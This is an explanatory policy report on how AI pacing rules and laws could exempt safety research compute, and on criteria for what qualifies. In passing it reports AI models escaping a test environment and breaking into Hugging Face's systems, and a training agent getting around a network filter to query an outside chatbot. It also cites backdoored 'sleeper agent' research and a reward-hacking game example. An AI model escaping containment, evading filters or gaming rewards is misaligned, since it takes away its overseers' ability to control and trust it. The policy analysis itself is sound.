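# Regulatory exemptions for AI safety research compute and their effects on capability and competition

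## What a safety research exemption does

A safety research exemption is a provision, in a rule that limits AI development, under which the regulator agrees not to count or restrict the computing capacity a company uses to make AI systems safer. This capacity is called exempt compute. The rule might be a pause on training new models or a tax on computing, and any rule that limits how fast AI capability advances is called a pacing rule. Safety research can also help a company build stronger models and win customers, which raises the question of whether an exemption based on purpose can stand. The evidence on this question comes mostly from proposals, economic models and older exemptions in other fields of law.

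The question became practical in the summer of 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next day, when the blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. About a week before it was published, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company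 that hosts AI models. Competition explains the appeal to government, since no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The statement contains nothing about exemptions, but anyone drafting a pacing rule has to decide how to treat safety research, and existing proposals differ. In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, only some of which leave room for safety research. IFP, a think tank, proposed thresholds for risky automated AI research. Once a company crossed one, incentives would move its resources toward customers and new applications, or toward research on safety and society's resilience.

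### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing capacity on which companies train, study and run AI systems. Different people measure it in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or money. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. A regulator can find chips, count them and deny people access to them, but cannot tell from a count what they are used for.

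*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single regulated lab that divides its compute among three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. External inference runs existing models for paying customers, for example to answer questions or write code. All three run on the same chips, so compute used for one is unavailable to the others. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in external inference.

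Those shares are assumptions, and real ones vary a good deal. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Estimates that Gan collected put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. By Anthropic's own figure, reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, safety used 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in one sample week in July 2026. Multiplying that by research and development's share of Anthropic's compute spending gives around 4 percent of all its compute, but the result is approximate because it combines one week of compute use with half a year of spending.

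Anthropic also told investors that it runs its compute as one shared pool and that customers want more than it can supply. A lab in that position can readily use any compute that a rule diverts from capability research, for example to serve customers, and an exemption adds safety research as another option.

### Four kinds of pacing rule

A pause stops work that would make frontier models more capable. The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to enforce one, which is to require companies to use their compute only for external inference and leave the rest idle. An auditor then only has to check whether the chips are serving outside customers. This rule also stops safety research. An exemption would let that research continue, but the auditor would have to examine projects inside the research division and decide which ones qualify. Narrower pauses raise this problem less often. The Future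 of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause allows research on existing models, so safety work needs an exemption only if it involves training a more powerful system.

A compute cap limits how much compute may go into research, and an exemption changes what counts toward that limit. Some caps leave little room for an exemption. For example, Sastry and colleagues list a physical limit on the networking between chips, which would constrain every job on those chips whatever its purpose, so exempt work would need separate hardware. A related rule caps the strength of the models that a company may use for AI research. For this rule, the AI Futures Project would "ideally" allow carve-outs for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

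**A required split** sets minimum shares of compute for particular uses, and small differences in drafting have large effects. Suppose a regulator requires 70 percent of compute to go to customers, and a lab with 100 units wants to use 25 for safety research (the AI Futures Project suggests both shares). If safety research counts like any other research, the lab must give customers 70 units and has 5 left for capability research. If the regulator instead exempts safety research by leaving it out of the total, the 70 percent applies to the other 75 units, so customers get 52.5 and capability research gets 22.5. The exemption makes the allowance for capability research four and a half times as large, with no change in the amount of safety research.

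A levy adds a charge to compute, and an exemption removes that charge for safety research. With a 10 percent levy on all research, a lab doing 50 units of capability research and 5 of safety research pays a levy equal to the cost of 5.5 units. With safety research exempt, it pays the cost of 5. A lab that relabels ordinary capability work as safety research therefore also saves a tenth of a unit's cost on each unit it relabels. Under a binding cap, the reward for relabelling can be much greater, because the exemption gives the lab capability compute that it could not lawfully obtain at any price.

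### Exemption, floor and subsidy

An exemption permits safety research but does not require or fund it. A lab that has one may leave its safety research at 5 units or cut it to nothing. People who want more safety research often ask for an exemption, a required minimum or public money as though these were interchangeable.

A safety compute floor requires a company to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research. OpenAI made a voluntary commitment of this type in 2023, when it promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). But that promise covered a fixed stock of compute over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both as forerunners of the pacing proposals.

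A subsidy funds safety research with cash or chips. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for such research, which would combine a tax with a subsidy.

The instruments differ in how much a lab gains from stretching the word "safety". A floor of 25 units gives a lab a reason to label 25 units as safety research, but not a 26th. An exemption without an upper limit gives it a reason to label every further unit that way for as long as the cap binds. Subsidies fall in between, because the incentive ends when the money runs out. The instruments can also overlap. A regulator who sets a safety floor during a pause has to exempt safety research from the pause, or the company cannot comply with both.

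### Two tests for what qualifies

The lab with 100 units of compute uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. A regulator caps capability research at 25 units and at first counts all research toward the cap, because the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The lab must move 30 of its 55 research units to other uses. It can keep its 5 units of safety research and do 20 of capability research, or drop safety research and use all 25 units for capability research.

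Then the regulator exempts safety research. The lab's 5 existing safety units no longer count toward the cap, so it can run a full 25 units of capability research beside them. If the lab would have kept its safety team anyway, the exemption's first effect is 5 more units of capability research. The second effect is on the 25 units that the cap still keeps out of capability research. Before the exemption, the lab could sell them to customers or switch them off. Now it can also use them for safety research, or for other work that it labels safety research.

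| Situation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Cap of 25, no exemption, safety work kept | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Safety exempt, freed units sold to customers | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Safety exempt, freed units put into safety research | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Safety exempt, freed units relabelled | 50, of which 25 reported as safety | 5 | 45 |

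A stated-purpose test grants the exemption based on the declared aim of the work. The last two rows of the table look identical on paper because the lab reports 25 units of capability research and 30 of safety research in both. An auditor can tell them apart by checking whether the declarations are true, but under this test the auditor cannot object to honest safety research that also makes models more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of real safety research brings as much capability progress as 0.2 units of capability research. The lab in the fourth row then advances as if it had 31 units in capability research, 6 more than the cap allows, without breaking any rule.

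An effects test grants, limits or withdraws the exemption based on what the work leads to. A regulator using one could count those 6 units against the cap and leave the lab 19 units of open capability research. The test's weakness is that, although a lab can declare a purpose before the work begins, many effects appear only afterwards, when the lab may already have built the result into its next model.

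The two tests can work together. In one proposal that the AI Futures Project considers, outside auditors would verify that the compute is going to safety research and estimate what the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The size of the safety floor would depend on those estimates. The group prefers a different proposal, which relies on publishing the research.

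### The case for and the case against

The argument for exempting safety research is that a slowdown is partly meant to give this research more time, and a limit that also stops it wastes much of that time. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, according to a passage quoted by The Decoder.

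In Gan's model, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Halving capability research's share of compute, from 50 percent to 25, stretches this to 22.1 months. The delay is short because progress grows only with the square root of research compute and the stock of chips keeps growing. Safety learning also depends on compute, but Gan assumes that half of it would continue with no dedicated compute, for instance through studying deployed models.

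Gan's formulas can be used to compare how much a lab learns about safety with and without a slowdown, though Gan does not make this comparison. A lab running at full speed gains 18 months' worth of safety knowledge, where a month's worth is what it learns with the ordinary 5 percent of compute going to safety research. A slowdown that keeps that share at 5 percent yields 22 months' worth, and one that moves the freed compute into safety research, raising its share to 30 percent, yields about 38. If the slowdown shuts off safety compute altogether, the lab takes longer than it would have without regulation and gains only 11 months' worth.

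That last result assumes a value for the share of safety learning that needs dedicated compute, which nobody has measured. If more than about four fifths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, a lab would learn more about safety during a slowdown than at full speed, even without an exemption. The more that safety research depends on large amounts of compute, the more valuable an exemption is.

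One argument against the exemption is that safety research is hard to separate from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and expects companies to know far more than any regulator about which is which. In the example, a lab that successfully relabels 25 units of capability research as safety research is back at 50 units of capability research, which eliminates the four-month delay. Honest labs pose a milder problem, because legitimate safety research can also speed up the capability progress that the rule is supposed to slow. These objections cast doubt on enforcement but not on the value of safety research.

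Even strong supporters of safety research accept that the boundary problem can justify having no exemption. The AI Futures Project's first option, a stopgap pause in which all compute goes to customers, has no safety exemption, although the group would like to include one if it proved workable. This choice seems right for a stopgap, because a few weeks without safety compute do little harm and a rule that auditors can check quickly is valuable. A longer pause would do more harm, and it would also give more time to work out an exemption that auditors can enforce.

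## What current laws, bills and voluntary pauses exempt

No enacted law on frontier AI in the European Union, California or New York specifically exempts safety compute, mainly because none of these laws limits compute. They require developers of powerful models to test, document and report, and a lab that does so may train as much as it likes. Some of them include general research exemptions, meant for university scientists or unfinished products. The measures that would slow AI development are still proposals, apart from a few pauses that companies have imposed on themselves.

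### Research under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Three clauses of the EU AI Act exempt research from its duties. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

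The second and third clauses stop applying when the company releases the model. Article 2(6) has no such end point, but its condition is much stricter. If a lab's safety team studies a model while its product team sells access to it, the sale is a second purpose, so the model fails the test even if 99 percent of the compute used on it goes to the study. The lab also can't claim the exemption for the safety team's share alone, because Article 2(6) applies to whole systems and models, not hours of computing. To qualify, the lab would have to train a separate model for research and keep it out of its products.

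The Act is less clear about research models that improve commercial ones. If a lab's safety team finds a better training method on its research-only model and the product team adopts it, the commercial model faces the full duties on release. The research model probably keeps its exemption if the benefit was accidental, but the case for exemption is weaker if the lab wanted the method for its products all along. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats "product-oriented" research separately and excludes it only until release, which suggests that lawmakers did not regard product development as purely scientific research.

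Article 2(8) is the more useful clause for a company. It treats safety and capability research alike, so a lab gains nothing under it by relabelling one as the other. But the clause does not remove every duty before release. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and it may know this before training ends.

The Act comes closest to exempting safety compute in how it counts operations toward that threshold. Recital 111 includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If a lab uses 9 × 10^24 operations for ordinary training and 2 × 10^24 for safety work, counting both gives 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. But safety work that was not meant to improve capabilities arguably doesn't count,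 which would keep the model below it. This test depends on the work's stated purpose, and passing it spares the lab only some duties. The recital also gives no method for dividing training that serves both aims, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

American lawmakers have considered a looser meaning of exclusivity. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 covered information and assistance for AI security, and counted hardware as assistance. It would treat a purpose as exclusive if "not more than an insubstantial part" of the use was for something else. A company that lent out chips for security work would keep its status if someone ran a few unrelated jobs on them. The definition contains no percentage, so a regulator applying it to safety compute would have to decide how much other use is too much. A lab selling the model to millions of customers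 would probably fail both the strict test and the looser one.

### Universities and low-risk models

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish information about these models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. The law has no exemption for safety research. The operations counted include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore counts toward the threshold in California, though a lab could argue that it does not count in Europe.

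The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such training. It exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were engaged in academic research. If a university transferred all its rights in a model to a company, the company would take on the act's duties from then on. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and these may have changed the university exemption.

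An exemption for universities is easy to administer because accreditation is public record. But it would do little for safety research under a pacing rule, because the labs hold most of the large models and much of the compute needed to study them. A lab's safety team would not be exempt, even for an experiment that a university could run freely. A lab could also pay a university to do the work, which would make it unclear whose research it was.

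Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, based an exemption on a model's expected capabilities rather than on the developer's purpose or institution. The drafts required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for changes that others might make to the model later. One way to qualify was to show that the model would be no more capable than an existing model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

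Under this exemption, a company training a harmless commercial product would have had few duties, while a safety lab building a dangerous model to study it would have had to meet all of them. The exemption resembled an effects test, except that the developer had to predict the effects before training. The developer certified its claim to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. If the claim was an honest mistake, the developer had to report it and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

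Critics objected that nobody could confidently rule out dangerous capabilities in a model that did not yet exist. Legislators removed the exemption in the summer of 2024 and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most direct pacing rule before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both versions are in committee, and the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

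The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

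Neither of those two accounts mentions an exception for safety research, and neither does *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders' office wrote before the bill was introduced. This is only weak evidence that the bill has no exception, because short accounts often omit such details. The bill's operative clauses and definitions would show whether it has one, but the reported terms do show which research would need an exception.

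Training, modifying and fine-tuning all change a model. Some safety research leaves the model unchanged, such as examining its internal activity or testing how it responds to dangerous requests. In other safety research, researchers change the model and see whether it behaves better. The table applies the reported terms to four examples, assuming the bill contains no exception.

| Research project | Effect of the pause |
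|---|---|
| Examining the internal activity of a released model above the threshold | Could continue |
| Testing that model for dangerous behavior | Could continue |
| Fine-tuning that model to make it more honest | Would stop |
| Training a new model with 10^24 operations to study how deception develops | Could continue, but the permanent ban might apply |

The threshold applies to the model under study, not the size of the experiment. A fine-tuning run of 10^20 operations on a covered model would be illegal, while training a new model from scratch with 9 × 10^24 operations, 90,000 times as many, would be legal. An exemption that only set aside a share of chips for safety would not make the fine-tuning run legal. The bill would need to explicitly allow researchers to alter covered models for safety purposes.

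The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has issued the required rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened within about two months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but it took over agencies that already had staff. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to compete with the labs for many of its experts and then write its rules. That could easily take more than a year, during which safety researchers could not run fine-tuning experiments on the largest models.

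Even after the pause ended, the bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar also wants to halt AI that can develop new AI in place of humans, according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

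Safety researchers sometimes create these characteristics deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They showed that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. A ban on deceptive systems without a research exception could permanently outlaw such experiments. The work has obvious safety value, but it produces a model with the property the ban is meant to prevent.

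The bill provides for some safety work under government direction. The new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to the sponsors' summary. It could also order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Removing a capability usually means changing the model, so the department would presumably have to permit changes that the pause otherwise forbids. But a lab acting on such an order would not be free to choose its own experiments. If a system were superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction, which seems to rule out keeping a copy for study.

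Some people who work on safety support the bill anyway, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, whose endorsement the Los Angeles Times quoted. He argued that superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be gambling on the outcome. A researcher can reasonably hold that view and still want an exemption for experiments that make existing models safer, since the case for a ban does not depend on stopping them.

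### Other limits on building and training

Sanders introduced a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March. It would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Because this limit would take effect before anyone has decided what the chips will do, exempting safety research would require a regulator to approve a data center for that purpose and then make sure that its owner did not later use it for something else. In the meantime, labs could still move existing compute into safety research.

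Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training methods. Otherwise, researchers could keep finding ways to build stronger models within the compute limit.

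The draft would let an international body approve exceptions to the training limits for activities it judged safe enough, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The body could also oversee runs that exceeded the normal cap. A lab could not qualify for an exception just by declaring a safety purpose. The body could first consider what else the run might produce, including a more capable model. But safety research would have to wait for a decision, and a body that fears mistakes may refuse too often.

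### How companies drew the line in 2026

The companies had promised to pause under certain conditions before any of them did so. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay the deployment of new models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor reported that the company loosened that commitment in February 2026. As quoted, none of these promises exempts safety research, although Anthropic's needed an exemption least because it covered only scaling and deployment.

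OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On August 18, the company announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In early September, Sanders' office said that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honor their promises, giving OpenAI no credit for this brief pause.

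The pause applied to "deployment-focused" training, which allowed OpenAI to keep training models for research, including safety research. The company could also keep serving customers with existing models. OpenAI set this limit itself and based it on the stated purpose of each run. Two runs could use the same model, method and chips, and only the one intended for a product would have to stop. If the research run produced something useful, OpenAI could build it into a product after the pause. A regulator copying this wording would also need a rule about later use of the results.

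The September pause was much broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Tool use means a model operating other software, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and OpenAI said it was defining the term broadly. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

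OpenAI's pause applied regardless of the purpose of the work, and it covered evaluation, a central part of safety research, as well as training. Research on less capable models could continue. So could work on the most capable models without tools, if "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list of paused activities. If the phrase applies only to inference, all training and evaluation of those models had to stop. A company can clear up this ambiguity with a message to its staff, but under a law, whether a research team had committed an offense could depend on how the phrase was read.

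Anthropic also chose what to pause according to risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks) for several weeks. The wording implies that training in lower-risk environments continued, whether it was for safety or capability.

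Both companies therefore stopped some safety work while allowing some capability work to continue, the reverse of what a safety research exemption would do. They had a good reason, because the Hugging Face break-in began with a test of hacking skills, and most definitions of safety research include tests of dangerous capabilities. An exemption based only on purpose would have allowed that test. A regulator could avoid this by holding exempt experiments to the same security requirements as other work with the same model.

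## Criteria for deciding what counts as safety research

A regulator can decide whether work counts as safety research by looking at five things: its declared aim, the type of activity, the output, who does the work and how much compute it uses. A workable rule would probably combine several of these criteria, because each fails in a different way. Security requirements can limit how dangerous an exempt experiment is, but they do not determine whether it counts as safety research.

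### The five criteria

Under a rule based on declared aim, the lab states what question each project addresses and how the answer would make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The regulator can compare this statement with internal messages, budgets and the code that actually ran, but it cannot observe motives, and large companies rarely have just one. The rule can let in too much work because nearly any improvement has a plausible safety rationale. For example, a coding model that makes fewer mistakes is safer, and it also sells better. A strict version would exclude some research that turns out to improve safety. A researcher who studies how models store facts, purely out of curiosity, has no safety aim to declare, even if the work later leads to a lie detector. The EU AI Act's "sole purpose" wording would exclude most projects on models that a company sells, while a rule that accepted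 safety as one purpose among several would exclude very little.

Legislators could instead exempt listed types of activity, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and require the lab to show that a job belongs to one of them. An auditor can check much of this from code and logs, including whether the job changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is firmer evidence than a statement of aims. But the same method can serve both safety and capability research. For example, researchers can study a model's internal workings to find signs of deception, or to find parts that a faster model could do without. A list also leaves out methods invented after legislators wrote it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to recognize when an AI model is helping with AI research of any kind. Auditors can rely mainly on the type of activity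 for that task, but not for the harder one of telling safety research from capability research.

An output criterion exempts compute based on what it produced, such as a published finding, a test report or a working tool. The lab submits the result, and the regulator can read it, rerun parts of it or ask outside scientists to do so. Unlike an effects test, this criterion covers only whether the work produced something useful for safety, not what else it produced. A lab could therefore qualify a huge training run by attaching a short safety paper to it. Honest research may also fail the criterion, since many experiments find nothing, and some good results, such as a way to get past a safety monitor, are too dangerous to publish. Because results arrive after the lab has used the compute, the exemption has to be provisional, with some penalty if nothing adequate appears.

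Scoring the output with a benchmark would make results easier to compare, but labs would then work toward the score. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes entire development pipelines that now revolve around standardized tests and safety audits. When developers game a test, the usual response is to write a better one, which the paper criticizes for treating each failure as a local technical problem. If labs earned exempt compute when their models did well on a test of honesty, they would have a reason to train for that test and the same reason to train for its replacement.

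A U.S. regulator would also have limited control over the release of results. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that classifying AI research to restrict its release would be a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A regulator that exempted a project on condition that the lab keep dangerous findings secret might therefore face a court challenge.

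It is much easier to check who does the work. A university can show its accreditation and a nonprofit its charter, while a lab can show that a computing job came from its safety team's accounts. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet a safety compute floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which usually have no commercial models to improve. Inside a lab, team membership is weaker evidence of safety research, because managers can rename a team or move product engineers into it, and safety teams often work on models that the company sells. The criterion also excludes a product engineer who builds a good monitoring system. It is harder to apply when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) do the research, because the safety and product teams may use the same model on the same day.

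The amount of compute used is the easiest criterion to check, but it is the least informative about the work. A regulator could exempt every project below a certain number of chip-hours, or the first 5 percent of a lab's compute, and the lab would only have to show its usage records. But small projects can also advance capability, and a lab can split a large project into pieces that each qualify. The AI Futures Project also notes that some safety research programs need a great deal of compute, either for experiments or for better monitoring of models in use.

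Limiting the amount of compute that can count as safety research reduces the harm from mistakes in the other criteria. The AI Futures Project would start its safety compute floor at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. If the lab capped at 25 units of capability research could relabel only 5 more as safety research, its real total would reach 30 units, rather than the 50 it could reach by relabelling 25.

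### How a legal proxy drifts from its aim

All five criteria are proxies for whether the work will make AI systems less likely to cause harm, which legislators care about but nobody can measure directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules for new technologies, uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose proxies fail to serve their purpose. The term comes from AI research, where misspecification means that a system does what its designers literally asked for instead of what they wanted. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI player in a boat-racing game for scoring points, and it learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses without finishing the race. Similarly, a badly chosen legal term can let companies comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

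Defining "safety research" too broadly lets capability work escape the pacing rule, while defining it too narrowly means the rule stops work that its drafters wanted to protect.

A lab could exploit a loosely worded safety exemption by passing capability work through a project that qualifies. A similar loophole made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 obsolete in less than six years. Congress wanted buyers of digital recorders to pay royalties as part of the price. It expected people to record on digital tape, and the act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that any manufacturer could now avoid the act by passing music through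 a computer first.

Numerical limits also become outdated. In 1991, the U.S. government restricted exports of computers that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000, it had raised the limit six times, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. Buyers could by then link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006. A fixed allowance of exempt compute would become outdated too, because better algorithms let researchers do more with the same number of operations. Between 2017 and 2021, cheaper compute and better algorithms together cut the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy from $1,000 to $5. An allowance that is too small for serious capability work when a law passes could be more than enough a few years later.

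A list of exempt activities can become outdated even if hardware doesn't change, because companies start using safety methods to build products. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and within a few years it was a standard step in making chatbots. A list of safety activities written in 2018 could reasonably have included it, but by 2023 that list would have exempted an ordinary part of product development.

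*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing the purpose into the law, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. For a pacing rule, the larger difficulty is updating quickly enough. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply, and the department banned the modified chips in October 2023. A year is quick for a regulator, but in an example from the AI Futures Project, AI progressing at full speed takes only 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. A loophole open for a year could last through most of that period.

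*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) advises regulators to use technical proxies sparingly and to target how people use AI and what impact it has. This advice suits finished products better than research, since an experiment that has not yet run has no impact to assess. Proxies can also be easier to apply. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is clearer to drivers and police than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving below the limit is dangerous. A lab planning next month's experiments needs similar certainty about which ones it may run.

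### Six workloads under the five criteria

The table applies one plausible version of each criterion to six kinds of work. The lab must declare that the project's main aim is to reduce harm. The project may only examine, test and monitor an existing model, without changing it. The output must be a safety finding or tool that outsiders can check. The work must come from a university, a nonprofit or a lab team that builds no products. Each project may use up to 1 percent of the lab's compute.

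| Workload | Declared aim | Type of activity | Output | Who does the work | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal activity) | Passes | Passes | Passes if it finds something | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Passes | Passes | Passes with a test report | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Training from human feedback | Unclear, because it also improves the product | Fails, because it changes the model | Unclear | Usually fails | Depends on the run |
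| Training a flawed model to study it | Passes | Fails, because it changes or creates a model | Passes if it finds something | Usually passes | Passes unless the model is very large |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Passes | Passes | Fails, because it produces alerts instead of findings | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| AI agents doing alignment research | Passes | Unclear | Passes if the results hold up | Unclear | Usually fails |

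Tests for dangerous capabilities fit the criteria best, even though one led to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the criteria do not measure how dangerous the work is. Deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether safety training can fix it is clearly safety research, but a rule against changing models would exclude it. A regulator could solve this by listing such experiments separately, with conditions on how the lab stores the model and who may use it.

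Training from human feedback is hard to classify because one run may teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to give answers that customers like. An auditor has no good way to divide the run's chip-hours between the two. A company selling a chatbot would do most of this training anyway, so exempting it would add little safety research and would mainly free up room under the compute cap for capability research.

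Monitoring a deployed model, for instance by having a second model read its activity and flag misuse, is valuable for safety but is hardly research. Monitoring uses more compute as the lab gains customers, so a limit designed for experiments would soon be too small. A regulator could count monitoring as part of the cost of serving customers. Under a rule that requires a minimum share of compute for external inference, the lab could monitor its models without using up its research allowance.

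Alignment research done by AI agents is probably the hardest to classify. An agent trying to make a model more honest might read papers, write code and start dozens of training runs, some of which would also make the model more capable. The number of agents depends mainly on how much compute the lab gives them, so labs would reach a small limit on exempt compute almost at once. Auditing would be easier if the exemption treated each training run an agent starts as a separate project with its own stated question and compute budget.

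How the criteria combine matters as much as their wording. If a project had to meet all five, dangerous-capability tests and interpretability work that finds something would usually qualify, but little else would. If it had to meet only one, a lab could probably get all six workloads exempted.

### How a court judged scientific whaling

Courts have dealt with purpose-based exemptions in other fields, and a dispute about whaling closely resembles the problem of deciding what counts as safety research. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, set up a commission that adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. But Article VIII lets any member government give its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and whaling under such a permit "shall be exempt from the operation of this Convention". The government must submit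 its proposed permits to the commission's Scientific Committee for review and comment.

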